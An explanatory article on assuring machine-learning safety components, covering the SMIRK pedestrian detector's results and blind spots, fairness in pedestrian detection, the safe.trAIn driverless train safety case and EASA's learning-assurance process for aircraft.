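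The simulator's catalogue offered eight suitable figures: three women, three men in ordinary clothes, a male construction worker and a boy. Each figure crosses the road from the left and from the right at 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 starting distances, which makes 560 scenarios per figure. In another 56, the figure walks or runs along the road. That gives 616 scenarios per figure and 4,928 in total. To test for ghost braking, the team added 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road.

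Images of the same figure look much alike, so the team never put one figure in two data sets:

| Data set | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

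This split prevents the detector from passing by memorising its test subjects. It also left the development data with no children or construction workers. The full data set included every type of pedestrian, as the data requirement specifies, but the model learned from only three adults.

The detector is YOLOv5, a widely used model that draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The developers trained it from scratch and set the minimum score for a detection at 0.448, aiming to keep false alarms on the development data within the 0.1% limit.

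### An alarm for unfamiliar images

On the 139,526 images in the internal test data, the detector missed very few people but exceeded the limit on false alarms. It raised 444 within 80 metres, or 0.42% per image, mostly for cones. It had learned to tell pedestrians from cylinders and empty road, but cones did not look enough like either for it to rule them out.

The anomaly detector exists for such cases. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on familiar images makes it good at rebuilding similar ones and bad at rebuilding others. If $x_i$ are the $n$ pixel values that go in and $x'_i$ the values that come out, SMIRK rejects the detection when

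$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2 > 0.004.$$

Early versions of the autoencoder used the entire camera image, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. The final version uses only the part of the image inside the detector's bounding box. It was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects nearer than 10 metres. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object beyond that distance, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in all later frames.

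The anomaly detector cut the false-alarm rate on the internal test from 0.42% to 0.012% and rejected every cone and sphere. It also raised the number of missed detections from 173 to 193, among more than 100,000 images of pedestrians. On this evidence it looks like an excellent safeguard.

### The road worker

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not helped develop the model, then ran the independent verification on 208,884 new images. The table gives the results of both tests, with and without the anomaly detector.

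| Measure | Limit | Internal test: model alone | Internal test: with anomaly detector | Verification: model alone | Verification: with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
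| Half-second windows with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row cannot reach 100%, because Borg and colleagues divide by all images and about 4% of them show no pedestrian.)

The verification report concludes that the system meets all the requirements. But the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses in verification, compared with 20 in the internal test. This raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, where a miss is most dangerous.

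In the results by data slice, 13 of the additional misses involved the woman, 203 the boy and 2,546 the man. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker. Borg and colleagues do not comment on this, but the likely explanation is that his work clothes looked like nothing in the development data, so the autoencoder reconstructed him badly and rejected him. The rejection was technically correct, because he was an out-of-distribution input, but the method measures only unfamiliarity and cannot distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object.

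The worker's results would probably have failed the limit on misses. The three figures appear about equally often, with roughly 29,000 images each within 50 metres, so the system missed the worker in about 9% of his images. The limit is 7%, but the team applied it to all three figures together and got 3.2%. The team also ran a separate check for the boy, whom the paper treats as the most difficult slice, and the system missed him in only 0.81% of images. The same check for the worker would have shown the problem. The worker's results also conflict with the requirement that a pedestrian's appearance should not matter.

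The last row of the table is also doubtful, because the paper gives two different limits for it. The requirement as written allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the paper's results tables use a limit of 3%. The verification result of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, so whether the detector passes depends on which one applies. An acceptance criterion offers no protection if its value changes between the specification and the test report.

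That row also shows that misses come in clusters. The system missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If each miss were independent, with probability $p = 0.0195$, the share of five-frame windows with at least two misses would be

$$1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4 \approx 0.4\%.$$

The observed share is about six times as high. This matters because designers often count on the next frame to correct an error in the last, but a person who is unfamiliar to the system in one frame is usually unfamiliar in the next.

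A developer could raise the rejection threshold, which would let more cones through, or add road workers to the development data. Adding road workers is better, but the team could then no longer use them as an independent test. It would need new pedestrian figures for verification, and testing with those might reveal another type of person whom the system rejects.

### From images to braking

An error in one image does not always cause an error on the road. To score a detection, the team compared the detector's box $A$ with the true box $B$ and calculated their intersection over union:

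$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

A score below 0.5 counts as a false alarm. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box too large, the detection therefore counts as a false alarm, even though braking would be right. All the false alarms that remained in the internal test after the anomaly detector was applied were of this kind. Borg and colleagues found the definition so confusing for newcomers that they recommend internal training on it.

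A count of missed images can also understate the severity of an error. Because a rejection is permanent, an error in one frame at 40 metres can disable the brake for that pedestrian until the car reaches them.

The team therefore also tested the whole system in the simulator. Six variables, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, gave 2,430 combinations. The team picked 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values, such as "child" with "far away", and 13 scenarios with objects, then repeated the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in every case and never for an object.

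Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed it before the impact. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Both count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and the system braked for him each time, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were independent random samples of real encounters, which they are not, 50 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails to brake in less than about 6% of cases. The evidence for the worker is much weaker because it comes from just four scenarios and four variations.

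### Whose accidents count

Borg and colleagues gave fairness a high priority and compared their mix of pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics:

| Group | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men, 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women, 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

The team based the mix of pedestrians on fatal accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce the risk of gender bias. This choice is defensible, but the statistics do not require it. Basing the mix on all accidents would have more than doubled the share of children. There are also only eight pedestrian figures, so the shares can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and only one of them is a child, a boy.

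More importantly, the percentages describe all the images together, but a model learns only from the development data. That data contains two men, one woman and no children as figures. A provider that wants to show balance should report the mix for each data set separately.

In the verification, the system still found the boy in 99.4% of the images that showed him within 80 metres. Beyond 80 metres, which is outside the required range, it found him in only 76%, because he covered so few pixels.

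Results for children are much worse in tests on real streets. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found clearly worse performance on children, and the larger audit by Li and colleagues later found the same in all eight detectors. The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and data set. At night the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that size is part of the cause, because children tend to occupy small areas of the image, as do undetected pedestrians in general. Only 591 of the roughly 20,000 people in their sample were children, so the exact night-time figures are uncertain, but there is little doubt that the detectors miss children more often than adults.

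Developers can respond with better data or better sensors. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) takes the sensor approach, with a detector for thermal cameras designed to find young pedestrians in bad conditions. The paper also notes that traditional data sets lack age labels, which leaves many developers unable to measure the gap.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. In the audit by Li and colleagues, three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed no significant difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that another detector, tested on a different image collection, did better on people with lighter skin. When the researchers used 1,000 images for each skin tone, this advantage remained on one metric and disappeared on the other. A provider therefore has to test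 its own detector in its own lighting conditions. SMIRK's simulator offered no way to test for differences by skin tone, and SMIRK's data requirements cover only gender and age.

Detection also varies with pose and occlusion across these groups. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors more often missed people seen from the side and people with parallel legs, which usually means they are standing still. The side view is especially concerning because it is how a driver sees someone crossing the road. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than hidden faces did. For the best detector, at a low confidence threshold, the increase was 6 to 7 percentage points for a hidden knee or ankle and about 2 for a hidden eye. Parked cars hide the lower part of the body, and SMIRK's empty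 road has no parked cars.

The newest results concern what a car does after it has detected a pedestrian. Some researchers propose using general language models to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross and changed only the pedestrian's personal traits. Qwen-3 stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female, 92% of those whose gender was not given, and 10% of those described as paralysed. Three other models stopped almost every time, although all four stopped less often for paralysed people.

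These tests involved no vehicle, and apart from GPT-4o the models were small enough to run on board a car. But they show that equal detection rates would not guarantee equal treatment if a learned model also decides when to brake. SMIRK avoids this problem by using a fixed braking rule, but it covers only upright pedestrians, and none of its eight human figures uses a wheelchair. Testing by slice cannot reveal poor performance on a group that the developers left out when they defined the system's scope.

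### Beyond the component

The simulator limits how far these results apply to real roads. It contains only scripted objects, so the detector never had to reject a signpost, a dog or a billboard with a face on it. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all objects another, so the radar input is unrealistically uniform. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect that for a real car, the requirements would change little and the work on data and deployment would change the most.

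The safety case omits security almost entirely. The team followed ISO 21448, which covers automotive hazards that arise without a malfunction and excludes deliberate attacks. The anomaly detector would be an obvious target, because anything that makes a pedestrian look unfamiliar to it can prevent emergency braking.

The project's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work. A commercial safety case would need to name a person or company responsible for each claim.

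SMIRK also has no operating record, so it cannot show whether the argument would stay valid in use. For deployed systems, Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component's performance while it runs and switches to a backup if performance falls short. Offline monitoring looks for changes that call the requirements into question. For example, clinical use of a prostate cancer diagnosis system to which AMLAS had been applied revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to its hazard analysis, where the first stage of AMLAS begins.

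Researchers have also applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. These studies show that people in more than one industry can follow the method, and SMIRK shows that people who didn't invent AMLAS can follow it too. None of these studies, including SMIRK, compares teams that use AMLAS with teams that don't. Paterson and colleagues list some basic questions that remain open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. SMIRK's borrowed thresholds and three-person development set are examples of both problems.

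York addresses the narrow focus on one component with a companion guide, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which covers the whole system. SMIRK's two collisions show why this is necessary. In both, the component recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, so it succeeded by the standards of its own safety case. Only a safety case for the whole vehicle can cover whether the car should have been going that fast, or whether it needs a radar that warns earlier.

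The BIG Argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), which York researchers published in 2025, widens the scope again by putting safety beside other ethical concerns, such as equity and privacy, in a single case. It draws on AMLAS and SACE for the technical parts and on PRAISE, an argument pattern by Porter and colleagues, for the ethical part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that PRAISE makes principles such as fairness and transparency top-level claims.

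For SMIRK, this would make the construction worker's results, otherwise one line in a table, evidence against a claim the developers have to defend. They would have to explain why people who work on roads should accept a higher risk so that drivers experience less ghost braking. They might have a good answer, such as that ghost braking would kill more people, but they would need figures on both risks to support it. The argument structure cannot provide those figures, and it would not have helped if nobody had looked at the results for men separately.

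## A driverless regional train: turning concerns into testable requirements

Metros have run without drivers for more than ten years, on lines where barriers keep people and objects away from the trains. Regional lines are open, so the driver has to notice and react when people cross the track or trees fall on it in storms. The German research project safe.trAIn worked on how a manufacturer could argue that a learned obstacle detector is safe enough to take over this task. Siemens led the project from January 2022 to March 2025, with partners that included research institutes, standards bodies and three testing companies. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, put the budget at about €23 million.

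The partners wanted a prototype and a worked-out approach to the safety case, not a complete safety case. Test runs on a working railway take great effort, so they planned to gather evidence in a simulated "virtual test field". In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens' train division, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß name two tasks for the detector: finding people on the track and finding objects large enough to endanger the train.

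The partners found more than 80 relevant standards, drafts and other sources, but there was too little experience with most of them to say how they apply at a given level of safety. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, advises against machine learning for any function with a safety integrity level (SIL), a rating from 1 to 4 in which 4 is the strictest. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, concludes that developers can still use machine learning if they justify the deviation and prove, for each application, that their safety measures work.

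### From a concern to a yes-or-no question

The project's method for producing that proof is the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, which Schnitzer and colleagues published in December 2024. It starts from the 24-hazard list of the power-grid study and turns each relevant hazard into requirements that are either true or false. The method has four steps:

1. AI experts, railway experts and safety engineers select the concerns that apply. A team that uses no synthetic data can drop the concern about synthetic data.
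2. They break each concern into goals narrow enough to measure. Nobody can measure "robustness" in general, but a team can measure performance in fog.
3. They write one or more verifiable requirements for each goal.
4. They apply metrics and remedies at the right stage of the lifecycle, and repeat this until every requirement is true.

AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case, structures a safety argument but is not based on assumptions about how AI models tend to fail. The Landscape adds a list of those weaknesses. The results go into a table with a row for each combination of concern, stage, requirement and metric, so an auditor can, for example, display only the rows about data preparation. For the project's safety case, Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute, used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence.

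Some requirements are not based on a measurement. For poor design choices, the paper suggests requiring that at least $n$ independent experts have approved the reasons for the design. A result of "true" proves that a review took place, but the quality of the review still has to be taken on trust. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that the goals may not cover the whole concern.

They illustrate the method with the track detector, a model that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They measure its performance by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that the SMIRK team used for boxes, applied here to pixels.

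This score has a weakness on a railway. Straight, level track fills a triangle in the image that narrows towards the horizon. If the nearest visible track is $d_0$ metres away, the share of track pixels beyond distance $d$ is

$$\left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^2.$$

With $d_0 = 10$, only 1% of the track's pixels lie beyond 100 metres. A detector that missed all of them would still score 0.99. Yet a train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs nearly 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so obstacles must be found in that distant 1%. A team that uses this score should set a separate requirement for each range of distances.

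### Wrong labels

Annotators have to mark the track in every training image, but one may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. The tops of the two rails cover about a tenth of the distance between the rails' outer edges. A detector that learned one convention perfectly would therefore score only about 0.1 against labels that follow the other.

Neural networks are fairly robust to random labelling errors, but consistent errors train them to do the wrong task. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require written labelling guidelines and a knowledge test for annotators. A human inspector must review more than $x$% of the labels. A program also flags images whose labels look doubtful, and someone corrects or removes them. The program relies on predictions from a second model, so its accuracy is limited by that model's accuracy.

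The remaining requirement concerns how much wrong labels would matter. The team takes a set of accurately labelled images, makes a copy with deliberately corrupted labels, and trains the same model on each. It then tests both models on separate, accurately labelled images. If $PI$ is the performance score, the requirement is

$$\left|PI_{F_{\text{acc}}}(D_{\text{test}}) - PI_{F_{\text{inacc}}}(D_{\text{test}})\right| \le \varepsilon_{\text{label}},$$

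where $F_{\text{acc}}$ learned from the accurate labels and $F_{\text{inacc}}$ from the corrupted ones. Both models need the same architecture and training setup as the real detector, or the result will not carry over to it.

The experiment measures the effect of errors that the team chose to add. If the team shifts a few outlines by a pixel and the scores barely change, the requirement is met, but the real data could still contain the confusion between rails and track. The added errors therefore have to resemble the mistakes that inspectors find.

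The review requirement has a similar gap, because it counts checked labels and not errors. Suppose inspectors check a random 1,000 of 10,000 labels and correct 50. This meets a requirement to review at least a tenth of the labels, yet about 450 wrong labels probably remain among the other 9,000. A limit on the estimated number of remaining errors would be more useful.

The project also changed everyday labelling practice at Siemens. The labelling process combines manual inspection with automatic checks, and Meller and colleagues report that the company's train division continues to use it outside the project.

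### Real and synthetic images

Few real images show a person in front of a moving train, so developers create them by running simulations, altering real pictures or using generative AI. A detector may then do well on synthetic images and badly on real ones. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

One requirement compares performance on the two kinds of image:

$$\left|PI(D_{\text{real}}) - PI(D_{\text{synth}})\right| \le \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

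The two sets must match in other respects, such as weather and objects on the rails. Otherwise a difference in content could hide the reality gap or be mistaken for it. The formula limits only the difference, so the team needs a separate minimum for performance.

Schnitzer and colleagues consider this comparison insufficient because the result depends heavily on which images go into it. They add a test of what happens inside the network. For each image, every neuron produces a number, its activation. The team records the activations in chosen layers for all the real images and all the synthetic ones, then measures the distance $\Delta$ between the two distributions:

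$$\Delta\left(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{synth}}\right) \le \varepsilon_{\text{act}}.$$

This can reveal a detector that scores equally well on simulated and real images but relies on different cues in each. It might, for instance, recognise simulated track by edges cleaner than any real camera produces. Its score on simulated accidents would then be weak evidence of how it would perform in real ones.

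Neither test solves the original problem, because both need real images for comparison and developers use simulation where real images are missing. A team can show that simulated empty track resembles real empty track, but it still has to assume that a simulated person lying across the rails is equally realistic.

In a later review of the project's results, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the project could not show that the reality gap was absent. They also knew of no publication that had shown this sufficiently.

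### Weather, dirt and attackers

For robustness, the team takes the conditions from the operational design domain. The paper lists six: sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden views, and geometric changes to the image. For each condition $i$, the team builds a test set $D_i$, mostly by altering real images, and sets a minimum score $v_i$:

$$PI(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

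Making the model worse on clean data can help a team meet the power-grid study's limit on the drop in performance, but it does not help them meet these minimums. The minimums can also vary with how likely and how dangerous each condition is.

However, separate minimums for each condition do not cover combinations. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and a low sun shining through a wet lens may be far worse than either problem alone. Schnitzer and colleagues also want a search for unknown conditions that make the detector fail, with a minimum score on the images found. A team that searches only briefly will tend to find mild problems, which make the minimum easier to meet, so the requirement should specify how thorough the search must be.

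As in the power-grid study, Schnitzer and colleagues argue that deliberate attacks can be excluded. Their reason is that the train's risk analysis rates the likelihood of such attacks as negligible. They add that researchers disagree about whether testing and hardening against these attacks is worthwhile. The requirement is met when a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways, but not necessarily security, approves the argument.

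The second reason is weak, since doubts about a defence do not make an attack less likely. Project documents are also inconsistent on this point. Meller and colleagues write that an AI system for trains must withstand attacks, and the project's development process includes collecting adversarial examples. A rail line runs for many kilometres through places that anyone can reach, so the argument should at least cover a printed pattern on a bridge or a tarpaulin that hides a person.

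### Where a threshold could come from

Schnitzer and colleagues leave every threshold in these formulas as a symbol. They want the interdisciplinary team to choose the values for each application. They warn that a fixed limit for one component could create false confidence, because the limit's effect on the train's safety may be unclear. Meeting all the requirements does not yield a probability of harm.

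For the complete detector, the project did set a number. Meller and colleagues write that regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, so a failure rate per hour would be of little use. The partners instead limited the probability that the detector fails when an obstacle is present:

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = 1 - \text{recall} \le 1\%.$$

Safety experts derived the 1% limit from event trees, which start with an event such as a person on the track and trace the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They assigned the function SIL 2. If each train in a fleet of 500 met one dangerous obstacle a year, the limit would allow about five misses a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a miss. The people who cross the tracks had no obvious part in setting the limit.

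The equation is also correct only if recall is calculated per encounter. Developers usually calculate it per image, and misses can cluster, as SMIRK's did. A detector with 90% recall per image might therefore fail in every encounter with a person in dark clothing.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99% takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. One train would need more than 300 years to meet that many obstacles in service. The test is hard to pass even in simulation. A detector that misses only 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance ($0.995^{300}$) of completing 300 encounters without a miss. The developers would need either a much better detector or a test with many more encounters that allows a few misses.

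### The driver as a benchmark

The threshold could also be based on the performance of human drivers. EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013, which governs how railways assess the risk of a new system, gives an applicant three options: follow established codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. EN 50716 makes the first option difficult for AI, and the project's event trees are an example of the third. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, 2025) argues that the driver can serve as the comparison in the second.

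The regulation requires the two systems to have similar functions and interfaces and to work in similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji consider a colour camera similar enough to the human eye. A detector that uses other sensors may need a further risk assessment, though it would still have to be at least as safe as the driver.

Somebody therefore has to measure how well drivers detect obstacles. The centre funded experiments with 43 qualified drivers in two simulators, one at the Technical University of Berlin and one at the German Aerospace Center. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or near straight track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The researchers varied the speed (40, 100 or 160 km/h), the size and contrast of the cubes, and the train protection system. They recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance.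 The published data contain 711 reactions.

Tagiew and Balaji describe the data but do not derive a performance target from them, report an average reaction time, or say which conditions slowed the drivers. They could not assume that the logarithms of the reaction times were normally distributed across 35 combinations of conditions, so they recommend rank-based statistical tests.

More importantly, neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes that drivers failed to notice, which is needed for a comparison with the 1% limit. The samples are also small, with 15 to 25 reactions in each combination. Even if all of 20 drivers had noticed a cube, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

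The simulator tests may also overestimate or underestimate drivers' performance. A run lasted about 10 to 35 minutes and contained two to eight cubes, whereas a real driver may go more than a year without meeting a dangerous obstacle. Expecting a cube probably made the drivers more alert than usual. But a screen shows less detail than the real view, which could slow their reactions. The same cube also looked about 1.8 times as wide in one simulator as in the other when it first appeared.

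Tagiew and Balaji also list results from earlier field experiments in Germany. The last column below adds the highest speed from which a train could stop within the median detection distance, assuming the driver brakes instantly and the train slows by 1 metre per second every second.

| Object | Median distance at detection | Highest speed for a stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 102 km/h |
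| Car, by day | 300 m | 88 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 79 km/h |
| Car or person at night, even in a safety jacket | under 60 m | under 39 km/h |

So at many ordinary speeds, a driver who sees a person will still hit them. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. These low rates are compatible with the 99% recall target, because a detector could find every person on the track and still prevent few collisions if it found them too late. A recall target therefore needs to specify a minimum detection distance.

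Matching the driver would also be too modest a goal at night, when a suitable sensor might detect objects farther away than a person can. It could also build human weaknesses into the acceptance criterion. In Russian field experiments, observers noticed an adult-sized target at an average of 323 metres and a child-sized one at 186 metres. A detector that matched those figures would meet the benchmark for both groups while giving children much less protection. It is fairer to require the same detection distance for everybody, because the train's stopping distance is the same.

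Drivers also do more than spot objects. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British rail industry, most of them current or former drivers. The interviewees welcomed technology that assists drivers but had little desire to replace them. Two explained that drivers have to know where the signals and level crossings are before they reach them, and that learning a new route takes weeks or months. A comparison limited to obstacle detection leaves out this route knowledge, which the makers of a driverless train have to supply in another way, for example with a map.

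One union safety officer pointed out that closing a railway adds to the total risk because some of its passengers will drive instead. An extremely strict threshold could have the same effect if trains then couldn't run for lack of drivers.

### Returning operating data to training

Railway companies traditionally update safety-critical software every few months or years, because each reassessment takes so long. A learned detector will probably need changes more often, as its cameras record new conditions. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the development loop the project uses to address this, which connects the engineering of the train, the training of the model and the safety work.

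Developers first test a new model on its own with a set of images. They then combine it with the rest of the software in the virtual test field, and later with the real computers and sensors. On the railway, the model starts in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but cannot control the train. It operates the brakes only in the field tests that follow. Each stage adds evidence to the safety case, which independent assessors must accept before the model enters service.

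During operation, monitors check for drift and out-of-distribution inputs. In an unfamiliar situation, the train should switch to a safe state, such as standing still. The recorded data go back to the developers, who retrain the model, repeat the tests and renew the safety case.

In shadow mode, a driver's sudden braking can reveal an obstacle the system missed, but this signal is lost once there is no driver. Because dangerous obstacles are rare, the operating data will consist almost entirely of clear track. The data can help developers reduce false alarms and notice new weather or camera faults, but they will contain few examples of the obstacles the system most needs to detect.

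Faster updates also make it harder to keep the safety evidence current. Zeller and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or operating conditions change, and how assessors can reuse earlier results for a changed system. Each release needs some test scenarios that the developers have never seen, just as SMIRK would have needed new pedestrian figures after retraining.

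The project automated part of this pipeline, but the loop never ran on a train in service. Zeller and Schnitzer write that methods for monitoring drift exist in the literature, but that nobody had applied them to the project's detector.

### What the assessors found

The project's final list contained 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for 17 of them, including wrong labels, discriminatory bias and lack of robustness. They excluded concept drift because, they argued, people will not change their shape during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had controlled the other four: the reality gap, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, and data drift. These four directly affect whether the detector will work outside its test set, so the count of 17 out of 22 makes the result look better than it is.

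TÜV Rheinland reviewed the example safety case and was more critical. Röhrig reports that the detector's performance in first tests was not yet sufficient for its intended use and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. The weak points included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the extent of the tests, and whether the tests represented real operation. The project had also used heat maps to show which parts of an image influenced the model, but their interpretation depended strongly on who looked at them.

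Limited data and resources may explain some of this. Test data arrived late, so the safety case was ready only near the end of the project, which the partners had already extended by three months. TÜV Rheinland was itself a partner and had led the work on the requirements, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh. It still considers the basic method promising if developers apply it more fully and precisely.

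Röhrig also found it unclear whether combining the detector's components improved its overall performance. Another German project, KI-LOK, shows why this needs measuring. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected a real signal detector to a simulated train in a shunting yard and ran each configuration 500 times. With a safeguard that stopped the train when an expected signal did not appear, 82.8% of the runs were free of dangerous situations. Adding a second safeguard, a conventional program that rejects doubtful detections, reduced that share to 63.0% because the program also rejected correct detections.

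Without either safeguard, every run was safe, but only because the detector reported false stop signals and the train halted almost at once. False alarms can also satisfy safe.trAIn's main criterion, which limits misses. A detector that reports an obstacle in every image has a recall of 100%, so the criterion also needs a limit on false alarms.

The assessors added a section on the uncertainties of learned systems, which they call "section 2½", to the technical safety report. It covers dangerous malfunctions that tests have revealed but developers could not fix without causing new problems. Conventional railway software has no comparable category, and assessors have no standard rule for how many such faults to accept. Röhrig expects their work to depend more on expert judgement and less on checking conformity with a standard.

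The most reusable results may be two published specifications that VDE, a German electrical engineering association, contributed to. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and 99004 covers how to describe a train's operational design domain.

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have approved a driverless passenger train that relies on AI obstacle detection on open mainline track. The closest result comes from AutomatedTrain, a separate project. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes how a Siemens regional train received a start command, tested itself and moved off without a driver on the open network. This demonstrated technical feasibility, which falls well short of safety approval.

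AutomatedTrain also has a much narrower operational design domain. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, it covers trips to and from the sidings without passengers, at no more than 40 km/h. At the braking rate assumed above, a train can stop from that speed in about 62 metres, compared with almost 1,000 metres from 160 km/h. The detector therefore does not need to cover most of the distant track that makes the regional train so difficult, although the safety of a person on the rails still depends entirely on it.

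## Machine learning in aircraft: assurance of the learning process before certification

An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop when it meets something unfamiliar, as a driverless train can, so aviation authorities want most of the evidence about a design before it enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have both spent years working out what that evidence should be for a neural network. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, requires the applicant to show that the data, training and tests behind a network were sound, because nobody can check a trained network line by line.

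### Code that traces to nothing

Makers of airborne software normally follow a standard known as DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. They break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

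A neural network can pass the coverage check without becoming more trustworthy. The code that runs it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so processing a single image can run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set in training, and the choice of 0.17 over 0.18 for a weight can't be traced to any requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

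A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input, although the paper also argues that networks break this assumption. The difficulty is that a requirement such as "find the runway in 99% of images" doesn't identify which images make up the other 1%, or which weights cause the network to fail on them.

Some networks avoid the problem because they replace something that engineers had already fully specified. The drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses large tables that give the best manoeuvre for each situation, and researchers have trained small networks to imitate them. Engineers can compare such a network with the table entry by entry and override it where the two differ. A network that processes images from a landing camera cannot be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible picture of a runway.

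### The W-shaped process

EASA describes learning assurance as a W-shaped process in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The W joins two of the V-shaped diagrams used in conventional engineering, in which requirements run down the left side and the matching tests run up the right. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. A camera that guides a pilot to a runway can illustrate the six steps.

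The applicant first writes data requirements by defining the operational design domain, including the range of distances, approach angles, weather and light, and working out which images the network needs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in this domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and check that each has enough data and that the network's output is stable within it.

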